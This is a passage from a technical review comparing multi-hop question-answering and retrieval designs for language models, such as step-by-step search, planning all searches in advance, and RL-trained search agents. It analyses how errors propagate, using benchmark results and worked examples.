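| A general instruction to check for errors | 38.5 |

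The general instruction did worse than the plain error message, which fits the earlier finding that models often fail to correct their own mistakes unless external feedback points them out. In a sample of 200 questions, ERASER intervened on 43 percent and fully corrected 30 percent of those, or about 13 percent of the sample.

About 87 percent of ERASER's interventions on GrailQA drew on the record of earlier steps. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage of working in steps, since a longer record gives the system more to check against. But some of the errors behind these interventions exist only because the system works in steps. The most common error, which accounted for 2,867 of about 8,060 interventions, was requesting the relations of something that had not appeared before, and a model that writes the whole query at once never makes that request.

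ERASER also misses mistakes that don't cause an error when the query runs. If the model picks a real but wrong relation, the query still returns entities. Huang and colleagues found wrong relations to be a particular problem on WebQSP. If the model leaves out the counting step, the query returns the designers' names instead of their number. Step-by-step execution therefore fixes the first two mistakes in the Reggie Pepper table much more reliably than the third, unless the model detects that the returned entities make no sense.

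Xiong and colleagues found the same weakness when they examined 100 wrong answers on WebQSP and CWQ. In 32 of them, the model had seen the right information but still wrote the wrong query, often because it misread the direction of a relation. This is an easy mistake to make with Freebase, which stores a film role as an unnamed node linked to the actor, the film and the character, so one simple fact spans two links. Another 19 errors involved elements that contradicted what the tools had returned, 18 came from failing to find the right entity, and 17 came from formatting mistakes, such as a badly written date in the query.

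Step-by-step retrieval can also get stuck. One iQUEST question was which child actor played in the film whose soundtrack is *Forrest Gump: Original Motion Picture*. The knowledge base returned nothing for the first sub-question. The model rephrased it five times and, between attempts, generated an unrelated sub-question about which films Asa Earl Carter had acted in. It finally named Haley Joel Osment from memory. Wang and Yu attribute such loops to gaps in the knowledge base, and the detour to irrelevant results. A fixed plan would have met the same gap but would not have added the sub-question about Carter.

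### Differences larger than the design

The choice of model often matters more than how the system builds the query. In tests with models that are now old, Interactive-KBQA scored 49.1 on CWQ with GPT-4 Turbo, 13.4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.8 with a 7-billion-parameter model not trained for the task.

The set of available operations also matters. *KBQA-R1* tested four models from early 2026 on 500 questions in two settings. The models worked in steps with feedback in both, but wrote SPARQL freely in one and used the six operations in the other. Using the operations raised average F1 by 11 to 18 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, rose from 55.1 to 71.6. The trained 8-billion-parameter model still did better, at 79.0. It was trained first on traces that a larger model wrote when given the correct operations, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

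Another difference is that KBQA-R1 is given the starting entity, while Interactive-KBQA has to search for it. When Xiong and colleagues supplied the correct entities, F1 rose by 7.4 points on WebQSP and 7.7 on CWQ. An advantage that large can hide a real difference between designs or create an apparent one.

These differences complicate comparisons with DecAF, a 2022 system that generates a whole logical form together with a direct answer. DecAF uses a much smaller language model but trains on the full benchmark, and it retrieves facts by keyword instead of being given the starting entities. In the results collected in *KBQA-R1*, DecAF scores 92.4 on GrailQA questions that resemble its training questions, slightly above KBQA-R1's 91.5. On questions with unseen relations, KBQA-R1 leads 85.2 to 77.3. One-pass parsing thus seems to work well when training has covered the relations but to fall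 behind when the model has to discover them. Some of the 8-point lead may come from giving KBQA-R1 the starting entities, although that did not put it ahead on the familiar questions.

The mix of question types can even change which system scores higher. On CWQ, Xiong and colleagues report an F1 of 49.1 for Interactive-KBQA with GPT-4 Turbo and 42.2 for DecAF. They tested equal numbers of each question type, although comparatives and superlatives make up only about a tenth of the benchmark.

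| CWQ question type | Share of benchmark | DecAF | Interactive-KBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 45% | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| Conjunction | 45% | 69.2 | 47.4 |
| Comparative | 5% | 18.0 | 47.9 |
| Superlative | 5% | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Equal weights | | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| Benchmark's own mix | | about 57.5 | about 52.4 |

The one-pass system scores higher on the benchmark's own mix of question types. DecAF has few training examples of the rare types, which may explain its low scores on them. Interactive-KBQA is weak on conjunctions, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to redundant conditions. One question is which country in the Mediterranean has Zonguldak Province. The province alone identifies Turkey, but the system also tries to find a relation for "in the Mediterranean", and this extra step can fail.

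### When a local search throws away the answer

Conjunctions also cause trouble for Think-on-Graph, a system by Sun and colleagues that searches the knowledge base without writing a query. It starts from an entity in the question, and at each hop a language model chooses which relations to follow and which of the resulting entities to keep. Keeping only a few entities limits the computation, but the system cannot recover an entity it has dropped.

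Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Chains*, illustrate the danger of discarding candidates early with a question about which country bordering France contains an airport that serves Nijmegen. The search finds the countries that border France and has to discard most of them before it looks at any airports, so it has no good reason to prefer one over another and may discard the right one. They also criticize Think-on-Graph for comparing each relation with the whole question. When a question asks what nation a notable person from some place governed, the system picks the relation for the country that contains the place, because that relation resembles "what nation", and never looks for the person.

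The paper's system, PDRR, first predicts whether a question is a chain or has parallel parts. It then writes all the steps as triples with blanks. For a question about where the artist of the Country Nation World Tour went to college, the first triple has a blank for the artist, and the second starts from that blank. In a chain, PDRR fills in the first blank, keeps the two best candidates (one is Brad Paisley) and tries both in the next triple. In a parallel question, it keeps all the results it retrieves for every triple and has the language model compare them. PDRR is a parse-once pipeline because the structure stays fixed once written, though it looks up relation names as it goes.

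With GPT-4o in both systems, the Hits@1 scores on CWQ were:

| Question type | Think-on-Graph | PDRR | PDRR with the correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 49.9 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Conjunction | 50.1 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| Comparative | 42.7 | 38.5 | 43.7 |
| Superlative | 37.1 | 34.5 | 36.6 |
| All | 48.9 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Predicting the structure helps on conjunctions, as Zhu and colleagues expected. In a separate test with GPT-4o, treating conjunctions as parallel questions gave 71.2 percent, while treating them as chains gave 56.0. Compositions showed the opposite pattern, with 67.2 percent as chains and 57.0 as parallel questions. A wrong prediction at the start therefore lowers the score, and GPT-4o often mistook conjunctions for chains. Some of these questions were still answered correctly because one condition left only a single candidate. For instance, in a question about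 the part of the United Kingdom where William Morris was a religious leader, the condition about Morris leaves only Wales. On WebQSP, PDRR scored 79.2 against Think-on-Graph's 80.2, partly because it split some one-hop questions into two hops.

PDRR's largest gain, however, came on compositions, where the second hop depends on the first and step-by-step search should work best. This is probably because PDRR compares relations with one triple at a time rather than with the whole question. iQUEST gets the same benefit from sub-questions that it writes one by one. On CWQ with GPT-4o, adding sub-questions raised its Hits@1 from 63.3 to 68.4, and looking one hop ahead raised it to 73.9. The version without sub-questions had no plan, so the experiment does not show whether writing all the sub-questions at the start would have worked as well. Together, the two papers suggest that giving each hop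 its own question matters, whether the system writes the questions at the start or one by one.

Wang and Yu also compared iQUEST with Think-on-Graph on questions grouped by number of hops, using GPT-4o and 100 questions per group. iQUEST scored 88 percent to Think-on-Graph's 87 on one-hop questions, 78 to 72 on two-hop, and 46 to 37 on three-hop. The widening gap fits the idea that an unguided search is more likely to go wrong as the chain grows, but groups of 100 are too small to be sure. iQUEST also made about twice as many model calls as Think-on-Graph on the longest questions.

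It is unclear how well Think-on-Graph performs. Wang and Yu note that its own paper reports 69.5 on CWQ, but Zhu and colleagues got 48.9 when they ran it. The published 69.5 is higher than any of PDRR's overall scores. On GrailQA, Think-on-Graph's published score of 81.4 is also higher than iQUEST's 73.5, although the two systems answered different random samples of questions.

Keeping more than one candidate protects against early mistakes in either design, because the right entity can still be chosen at the next hop or in the final comparison if it was ranked second at first. When Zhu and colleagues let PDRR keep two triples per hop instead of one, its accuracy on compositions rose from 61.2 to 67.2 percent. Keeping a third added only 0.6 points.

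### Valid steps that make a wrong query

A correct breakdown of the question does not guarantee a correct query. Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Decomposition* on ordinary databases, which store facts in tables and are queried in SQL. They wrote 100 questions about a database of US bridges and compared two methods. In direct generation, the model wrote the whole SQL query at once. In decomposition, it divided the question into sub-questions, wrote a query for each, and combined them into one final query. With both methods, the model received the same description of the database and could repair the query up to twice after running it.

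Decomposition did not help. GPT-4o answered 90 questions correctly with direct generation and 86 when the researchers pushed it to decompose by default. GPT-4.1 mini answered 86 and 85, as decomposition corrected five wrong answers and made six right answers wrong. Neither method was significantly better, though a test of this size could miss a difference of several points. GPT-4.1 mini took 20.3 seconds per question with decomposition and 6.1 with direct generation.

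The sub-questions were rarely at fault. Human reviewers judged 250 of 258 valid (96.9 percent), and in 76 of the 82 questions they came from, every sub-question was valid. In one failure, the system combined reasonable steps in the wrong order. The request was for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and total deck area. The ranks should have covered all states, but the combined query cut the list to 15 before ranking.

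Liao and colleagues conclude that writing and combining the partial queries causes more errors than breaking down the question does. They give examples but do not count the failures of each kind. The numbers roughly support their conclusion. GPT-4.1 mini gave 15 wrong answers with decomposition, so even if all six flawed breakdowns led to wrong answers, most of the errors would need another explanation. However, "valid" is a fairly weak standard, because it means only that a sub-question is a relevant and logical step, and a list of valid steps can still leave one out.

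This pilot shows that a strong model can write a full query reliably when it knows what the database contains. The bridge database has 34 columns, and the model received a description of the relevant ones with each question. On Freebase, the model has to choose among thousands of relations that it may never have seen. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast with ERASER, whose guidelines raised F1 by 16.8 points on GrailQA but accuracy by only 5.5 points on WikiSQL, where each question concerns a single table. Feedback after each operation probably helps most when the model can't see in advance the names of the columns or relations it needs. The pilot did not test such feedback, because decomposition wrote all its sub-questions at the start.

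## Planning all the searches before reading anything

A planner that works with ordinary text doesn't need the exact relation names that a Freebase query requires, but it has to predict what each search will return because later steps depend on the results. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) tested an early system that plans all its searches in advance.

ReWOO has three parts. The planner, a language model, writes the full list of tool calls without seeing any results, and gives each future result a label, such as #E1 or #E2. The workers, which are search tools or language models, run the calls in order, and software replaces each label with the actual result. The solver, another language model, reads the question, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

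In one run, the question was who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito.

| Label | Call in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| #E1 | Search Wikipedia for Jon Raymond Polito | An article that names seven of his films |
| #E2 | Ask a language model for the name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1 | *The Rocketeer* |
| #E3 | Search Wikipedia for "#E2 film version" | An article about the film *The Rocketeer* |
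| #E4 | Ask a language model who made #E2, given #E3 | Dave Stevens |

Xu and colleagues gave the same question to ReAct, a 2022 system that repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and receives the result. ReAct searched for Polito, listed his films in a thought, picked *The Rocketeer* and searched for it. Its answer was also Dave Stevens.

Both answers are wrong. *The Crow*, another film in the article, adapts a 1989 comic by James O'Barr, while Stevens's Rocketeer first appeared in 1982. The fixed plan had no step for checking the date. ReAct could have added one when the article it retrieved gave no date for the comic, but it still identified Stevens as the creator of the 1989 comic. As in the Deadbeat Darling example, both designs kept the same wrong bridge entity to the end.

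### What ReWOO gained over ReAct

The main purpose of ReWOO was to save tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. ReAct calls the model once per step and sends it everything again each time. Suppose the instructions, examples and question take up *F* tokens, and each step adds *m* more. Over *k* steps, ReAct's model reads:

*kF* + *mk*(*k* − 1)/2

The combined input to ReWOO's planner and solver is at most about 2*F* + *mk*. With five steps, the total input is 5*F* + 10*m* for ReAct and 2*F* + 5*m* for ReWOO, and the gap widens with more steps.

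Xu and colleagues compared the systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date.

| | Reasoning without tools | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-judged accuracy | 41.6% | 40.8% | 42.4% |
| Exact match | 22.4% | 32.2% | 30.4% |
| Tokens per question | 482 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| Accuracy when every tool fails | | 0% | 13.2% |

The token saving is large, but the difference in accuracy could be chance. ReAct did better on exact match, and by the judge's scores, the model was about as accurate without searching. Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64 percent fewer tokens on average. Xu and colleagues also report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the scores they list average 60.9 for ReWOO and 58.3 for ReAct, a gain of 2.6 points.

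For the last row of the table, the researchers made every tool return a message that it had found no evidence. ReWOO's remaining correct answers probably came from the solver's memory, since it had no other source. This shows that ReWOO handles missing evidence better, but a wrong bridge entity is a different problem because it is plausible enough for the next step to use.

Xu and colleagues were surprised that planning all the searches before reading any results did not lower accuracy, so they examined 100 failed HotpotQA answers from each system. A failure could have more than one cause.

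| Cause | ReAct | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that strayed from the question | 76 | 51 |
| Search found nothing relevant | 20 | 29 |
| Ran out of tokens | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong conclusion from correct steps | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous question or faulty reference answer | 17 | 17 |

ReAct often got stuck in a loop, alternating between two failing tools until it reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. A fixed plan can't loop this way. Current models accept far longer inputs, so the limit would matter less now, though a loop would still waste searches.

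ReWOO's plans failed more often because of wrong expectations. A typical plan looked up a person on Wikipedia and then asked a language model to extract the person's age from the article, but the article sometimes didn't give it. Xu and colleagues also point out that some tasks give a planner very little information to work with. In the ALFWorld household simulation, a planner asked to put a vase in a safe has to list every drawer, shelf and cabinet where the vase might be, whereas a step-by-step system can stop looking once it finds the vase.

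Separating the plan from the results also lets researchers train a model on planning alone. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 plans that had led to correct answers. As ReWOO's planner, it roughly matched the much larger GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA and two other benchmarks.

### Sorting sub-questions by what they depend on

ReWOO's plan is a list. LogicRAG, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *You Don’t Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG*, introduced, also records which sub-questions need the answers to which others. It works as follows:

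1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. The model draws an arrow from each sub-question to any other that needs its answer. The arrows must not form a loop, which makes the result a directed acyclic graph.
3. Software puts the sub-questions in an order in which each one comes after everything it depends on. This is called a topological sort.
4. The system searches for each sub-question in turn, using the answers it depends on, and adds what it finds to a running summary.

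The passages for sub-question *p*ᵢ are *C*ᵢ = *R*(*p*ᵢ | answers to the sub-questions that *p*ᵢ depends on), where *R* is the search.

LogicRAG also runs fewer searches by merging sub-questions at the same level of the graph. In the MuSiQue question about McDonaldization and Horndean, it would look for McDonald's and England with one query. But each search returned only three passages in the main tests, and those would have to cover both subjects.

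Chen and colleagues call LogicRAG adaptive in the sense that it builds a new graph for each question. They contrast it with systems that turn the whole document collection into a graph before anyone asks a question. Kang and Li class LogicRAG with systems that plan in advance, and it does write the sub-questions, their dependencies and their order before the first search.

During execution, LogicRAG adjusts the wording of each search and updates its running summary as results come in. If a search finds too little, the model can also add sub-questions and update the dependencies. LogicRAG is therefore mostly a parse-once pipeline. The ability to add sub-questions is unlikely to help when a badly chosen sub-question returns plausible passages, because nothing then appears to be missing.

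Chen and colleagues tested whether the model should decide when to move on from a group of sub-questions. When it could, it tended to write nearly the same query again and again. Forcing it to move on after each search used fewer tokens and gave similar accuracy on all three benchmarks, so LogicRAG does this by default. Letting the model repeat a search seems to help little here, but the test did not let it replace the plan.

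LogicRAG did best when the question named the entities it needed. It answered 83 percent of HotpotQA's comparison questions and 58 percent of its bridge questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it answered 89 percent of comparison questions, 50 percent of compositional ones and 39 percent of the inference questions that pack two hops into one phrase. This pattern would be expected if unknown entities make planning harder. However, the HotpotQA baseline from 2018 had a similar gap without any plan, and Chen and colleagues don't break down the other systems' scores by question type. They also compared LogicRAG mainly with graph-based systems and did not include IRCoT or Self-Ask, so their results are weak evidence on whether to plan early or late.

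The model sometimes finished early even with the remaining steps written down. LogicRAG used fewer search rounds on four-hop questions than on three-hop ones. Chen and colleagues found that on long questions the model sometimes became confident too soon and answered from partial information.

### Planning, dependency and rewriting errors

Kang and Li describe three kinds of error that can occur when a system writes its sub-questions in advance.

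A planning error is a wrong or missing step. When asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, LogicRAG planned to look up the composer's label instead of the guitarist's, so it named the owner of the wrong label. Planners can also choose the wrong tool. Xu and colleagues looked at 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but not with seven. In 17 of them, the plan misused a tool, for example by looking up a celebrity on the restaurant-review site Yelp.

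A dependency error is a wrong link between sub-questions, or a wrong order. On the *Darlings* question, LogicRAG searched for the city where "the performer" formed without first identifying the performer. It retrieved passages about bands from other cities and never searched for the performer. The topological sort does not prevent this, because it only follows the arrows the language model drew. A graph with a missing arrow still has no loops, so it passes the check.

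A rewriting error happens when the system has an answer but doesn't insert it correctly into the next sub-question. Suppose the system finds Kevin Drew but leaves the next query as "In which city did [answer 1] form a band?" The search engine would return passages about bands in general. The system could also insert the wrong name, such as the album's title. Kang and Li associate these errors with Hi-Q and REAP, two systems in which a language model rewrites the sub-questions as answers arrive.

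ReWOO's software always fills in a placeholder, but it uses whatever the earlier step returned, even if that step failed. In a question about who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be the Same Again", the first search failed, so #E1 became an error message with a list of similar titles. The next step gave this message to a language model, which still named Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes, presumably from memory. The final answer was correct, so a fixed plan can recover from a failed step when later steps don't depend entirely on it.

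Placeholders also weaken Kang and Li's claim that a plan written in advance has to guess bridge entities. A plan that contains "[answer 1]" leaves the name open until a search finds it. The planner still has to guess what kind of thing the answer will be and how it leads to the next fact, such as that the performer of *Darlings* formed a band, or that an article about a person will give the person's age. The *Top Gun* error came from misreading the question, not from guessing an unknown name. The question makes clear that the guitarist's label is the one that matters, and a step-by-step system could misread it in the same way.

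Step-by-step systems can also make something close to a dependency error. On a question about which of two films has the older director, Kang and Li's own system, DeFT-RAG, searched for the birth date of the director of *Return to Cabin by the Lake* before identifying the director, and found no answer. It then searched for the director's name and found the birth date, but it ran out of steps and chose the wrong film. On questions of this type, 38 percent of sub-questions with an unresolved description, such as "the director of" a film, got no answer, compared with 4 percent of those about a single relation.

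Kang and Li do not count how often LogicRAG makes each kind of error, so it is unclear how much these errors contribute to its failures in their tests. With gpt-4o-mini, LogicRAG got about half of the MuSiQue questions wrong.

### Using grammar to set the order

If language models write unreliable plans, a system could instead take the structure from the question's grammar, as *TreeRare* (Zhang, Liu and He, 2025) does. It uses a standard parser to split the question into nested phrases, then works upward from the smallest. At each phrase, a language model writes up to three queries based on the whole question and what the system found for the smaller phrases inside it. The system retrieves 15 paragraphs per query and writes a short answer. A final call combines the answers from all the phrases.

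TreeRare mixes the two designs. It fixes the phrases and their order before the first search but writes the queries as it goes. One question was which screenwriter of *Evolution* also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. TreeRare used the phrase about *Evolution* to find the screenwriters David Diamond and David Weissman and their other film, *The Family Man*. It reached the same film by a second route, starting from the phrase "Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni". An error on one route might have shown up as a conflict with the other, though the system also asked several questions more than once.

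Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of grammatical tree. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies, while a constituency tree nests phrases inside larger phrases. The table gives the share of responses that contained the correct answer, averaged over 500 questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. ReAct used the same search engine as TreeRare.

| Model | ReAct | TreeRare, dependency tree | TreeRare, constituency tree |
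|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 45.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 50.1% | 51.5% |

TreeRare leads with all three models, but some of its lead may come from searching more widely, since it can run three queries at every phrase while ReAct had at most eight steps. The scoring also favours answers that name several candidates. TreeRare's answer to the *Evolution* question named both screenwriters, so it would count as correct whichever of them was the reference answer.

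A simpler version relies on the question's structure alone, without any intermediate answers. It uses the question's phrases as queries, ranks the results with a second model and gives the language model the best 15 passages. With dependency trees, this version scored 52.8 percent on HotpotQA, compared with 47.3 for a single search and 48.6 for IRCoT. On MuSiQue it scored only 13.8 percent, slightly below the single search (15.1) and IRCoT (14.8), probably because no phrase in the question names a bridge entity, and MuSiQue is stricter than HotpotQA about requiring one.

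The full TreeRare system scored 24.0 percent on MuSiQue with the same kind of tree. When Zhang and colleagues passed the raw passages upward instead of intermediate answers, the score fell to 15.5 percent. This suggests that TreeRare's gain on MuSiQue depends on using earlier answers in later steps, although the longer text could also have confused the model.

A question's grammatical structure does not always give a sensible order for searching. One question asked what type of forum a former Soviet statesman had initiated. Working up the parse tree, TreeRare first tried to identify "a former Soviet statesman", a description that fits many people. It named Yegor Gaidar at one point and Mikhail Suslov at another, and ended with the Gaidar Forum. Zhang and colleagues also note that parser mistakes can propagate up the tree.

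### Whether a tree of sub-questions prevents drift

The main argument for fixing the structure early is that it keeps the search from drifting away from the question. Shi and colleagues make this argument for their system, RT-RAG, which builds a tree before it starts searching.

RT-RAG first has a language model list what the question asks for, which entities it names and which ones are unknown. The model then splits the question in two, and keeps splitting the parts until each needs only one search. Later parts contain placeholders such as "[answer from N1]". RT-RAG answers the lowest parts first and combines their answers on the way up. For each search, it samples five answers and keeps the most common one. If the evidence is insufficient, it rewords the query. It can also drop a lower-level question that has no answer and search for the question above it directly, so the tree of questions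 isn't completely fixed.

One HotpotQA question asks for the home city of the author of a famous novel about the life of a roe deer. Self-Ask correctly identified the author as Felix Salten. It then asked for the novel's title, which it didn't need, and for Salten's birthplace instead of his home city, so it answered Pest. RT-RAG had already planned the sub-question "What was the home city of [answer from N1]", which kept the original wording, and it answered Vienna.

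Kang and Li report a similar case from DeFT-RAG. The question was when Barcelona signed the player people had compared Messi to. DeFT-RAG found Diego Maradona, but its next question was about his date of birth. In both cases the system found the right bridge entity but did not keep to the fact that the original question required. A plan written at the start can prevent this if it states the last step correctly.

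To make a bad plan less likely, RT-RAG generates five candidate trees and picks the most common form, comparing only their depth and number of sub-questions. Five trees that all included a sub-question about the composer's label in the *Top Gun* question could have the same form as five correct ones, so this vote would not catch the mistake. Removing the vote lowered F1 by 0.8 to 3.1 points on the three benchmarks.

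Shi and colleagues compared RT-RAG with other systems on 200 questions from each of the same three benchmarks. The table gives average F1.

| System | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One search for the original question | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Sub-questions written first, then a search for each | 51.5 | 43.4 |
| IRCoT (step by step) | 53.6 | 41.7 |
| Self-Ask (step by step) | 50.2 | 44.4 |
| RT-RAG with a tree of one level | not tested | 52.3 |
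| RT-RAG | 64.9 | 63.3 |

RT-RAG does much better than both step-by-step systems, but planning first does not seem to be enough to explain the gap. The simpler system in the second row also writes its sub-questions before searching, yet with both models it scores between IRCoT and Self-Ask. With Qwen2.5-14B it does worse than a single search.

With only one level, RT-RAG still scores about 8 points above Self-Ask and 11 above IRCoT, so a substantial part of its lead must come from something other than a deep tree, perhaps from sampling several answers and rewording queries. Allowing deeper trees adds another 11 points, mostly from the second level. This is good evidence that breaking questions down helps RT-RAG, but it doesn't show that the breakdown has to come before the first search, because Shi and colleagues did not test a version that wrote the same sub-questions one at a time.

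The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, RT-RAG beat the best other system by 12.5 points of F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3.9 on MuSiQue and 0.5 on HotpotQA. 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are built from templates, so they have a regular structure and are probably easier to plan for than questions written by people.

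## Choosing each search after reading the last result

IRCoT, Self-Ask and ReAct, all from 2022, established step-by-step retrieval by prompting ordinary language models to choose each search after reading the last result. Many newer systems train the model to search.

### How IRCoT works

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, introduced IRCoT. The same team had built MuSiQue. The system works as follows:

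1. Search with the original question and collect the top few paragraphs.
2. Give the language model the question, the paragraphs and its reasoning so far. Keep only the first new sentence it writes.
3. Use that sentence as the next query and add the results to the collection, up to 15 paragraphs in total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a sentence contains "answer is:" or the system reaches eight steps.
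5. Give the question and the collected paragraphs to the model, which reasons from the beginning and answers.

One question asks which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in. The first search finds an article about the ride that doesn't give the country. The model writes that Mack Rides manufactured it, and a search using that sentence finds the company's article.

Step 5 discards the earlier reasoning, so a wrong sentence can affect the answer only through the paragraphs it led the system to collect or miss. Trivedi and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the first round of reasoning. Similarly, Diehl and Lim (2026) report in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* that, with newer models, one fresh call can give the right answer even when wrong intermediate steps have added false evidence, if the system has also collected the relevant evidence.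 A wrong bridge entity is harder to repair this way because it often keeps the system from finding the later evidence.

Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search per question, using 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. In the fourth, IIRC, each question is about a passage that lacks some of the information needed to answer it. The table shows IRCoT's gains, in percentage points, with two models that are long out of date.

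| Measure and model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed paragraphs found, GPT-3 | +11.3 | +22.6 | +12.5 | +21.2 |
| Answer F1, GPT-3 | +7.1 | +13.2 | +7.1 | no gain |
| Needed paragraphs found, Flan-T5-XXL | +7.9 | +14.3 | +3.5 | +10.2 |
| Answer F1, Flan-T5-XXL | +9.4 | +15.3 | +5.0 | +2.5 |

Both methods could collect at most 15 paragraphs, so the gains come from better-aimed queries rather than a higher limit. But neither method writes a plan, so the experiment shows that searching again helps without testing whether it helps to delay planning.

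The researchers also checked GPT-3's reasoning by hand on 40 questions per benchmark and counted the chains with at least one false statement. On HotpotQA, IRCoT produced 50 percent fewer such chains than a single search did, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it produced 40 percent fewer. GPT-3 made the most errors when it didn't search at all. One MuSiQue question is about the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. Without searching, GPT-3 named the band The The, gave its birthplace as London and answered the Tower of London. With IRCoT, it identified the performer as Jane Siberry, her birthplace as Toronto and the castle as Casa Loma.

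### How Self-Ask and ReAct differ

Self-Ask prompts the model to write a follow-up question, sends it to a search engine and adds the answer to the same prompt. IRCoT instead searches with a statement the model has already made, which may be a guess. If the model wrote that Deadbeat Darling performed *Darlings*, IRCoT would search for that claim, whereas a Self-Ask query such as "Who performed *Darlings*?" does not assume an answer. This should make Self-Ask less likely to search for support for a guess, at least at that hop.

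*ReAct* lets the model choose its actions. In the version that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested on HotpotQA, the model could open a Wikipedia page by its title, find the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, or finish with an answer. Before each action it wrote a thought, in which it could break down the question, note that a page lacked a fact, or decide to reword a search. A thought can therefore contain a plan, but the model can depart from it.

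Yao and colleagues expected this to reduce error propagation, because the model checks its reasoning against outside information. They labelled a sample of 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from the same model reasoning without a search tool:

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Reasoning without search |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
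| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that didn't match the reference wording | 29% | 28% |

Searching removed one source of early mistakes but added others. Yao and colleagues found that an uninformative search derailed the model's reasoning and made it hard to recover. ReAct's exact match on HotpotQA was 27.4 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for reasoning without search. The search tool was deliberately weak, which probably accounts for some of the failures. Exact match rose to 35.1 percent when the system had a fallback. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the system used the most common of 21 answers that the model gave without searching. That vote alone scored 33.4 percent.

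### Training a model to search

Prompting a small model to search in steps can do more harm than good. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with the same search engine and three passages per search. Answers were scored by exact match.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.3% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
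| One search | 29.9% | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| IRCoT, by prompting | 13.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 38.2% | 19.6% |

IRCoT did worse than a single search on two of the three benchmarks, although it beat a single search in its original tests. A comparison that uses an untrained small model may therefore underestimate how well step-by-step retrieval can work.

Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. The model reasons in writing and puts a query between two markers when it wants to search. The software pauses it, runs the search, inserts the passages and lets it continue until it answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The reward depends only on the final answer:

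*r* = EM(final answer, reference answer)

A run that finds Kevin Drew and Toronto but picks the wrong bus terminal gets a reward of 0, the same as a run that follows Deadbeat Darling to New York. A run that guesses Toronto Coach Terminal after a useless search gets 1. The reward therefore doesn't identify which step went wrong. Jin and colleagues also excluded the retrieved passages from the training signal, so the model learned only from text it generated. Average exact match over seven benchmarks was 43.1 percent with this exclusion and 34.3 percent without it.

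In *Search-R2*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final answer doesn't solve error propagation, because one irrelevant early query can misguide every step after it. Their system first judges whether a finished run is coherent. If it isn't, the system looks for the step where the run first went wrong, keeps everything before it and generates the rest again. The same language model searches, judges the run and chooses where to restart. Restarting only helps if the model chooses the right step, and Pothuru and colleagues found that models often misidentify the hop where a search went wrong, even when given the correct answer. Search-R2 trains the model to choose better by rewarding restart points that lead to correct answers.

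Among other 2026 methods, *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) rewards progress at individual steps, and *R²-Searcher* teaches the model to reflect after a failed search.

### Whether trained models correct more of their mistakes

Higher scores after training could come from making fewer mistakes or from correcting more of them. The closest to a direct test used software tools, not multi-hop search. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave 191 partial runs, each containing a failed tool call, to a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for the original. This is good evidence that training can improve recovery in general, but a failed call is easier to notice than a search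 that returns a normal-looking page about the wrong band.

Search agents seem to vary widely in how well they recover from a wrong answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that models had given from memory and put each one back into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. They then supplied passages containing the right answer and turned search off. When the earlier reply sounded confident, Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points, while Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-120b lost two points or less.

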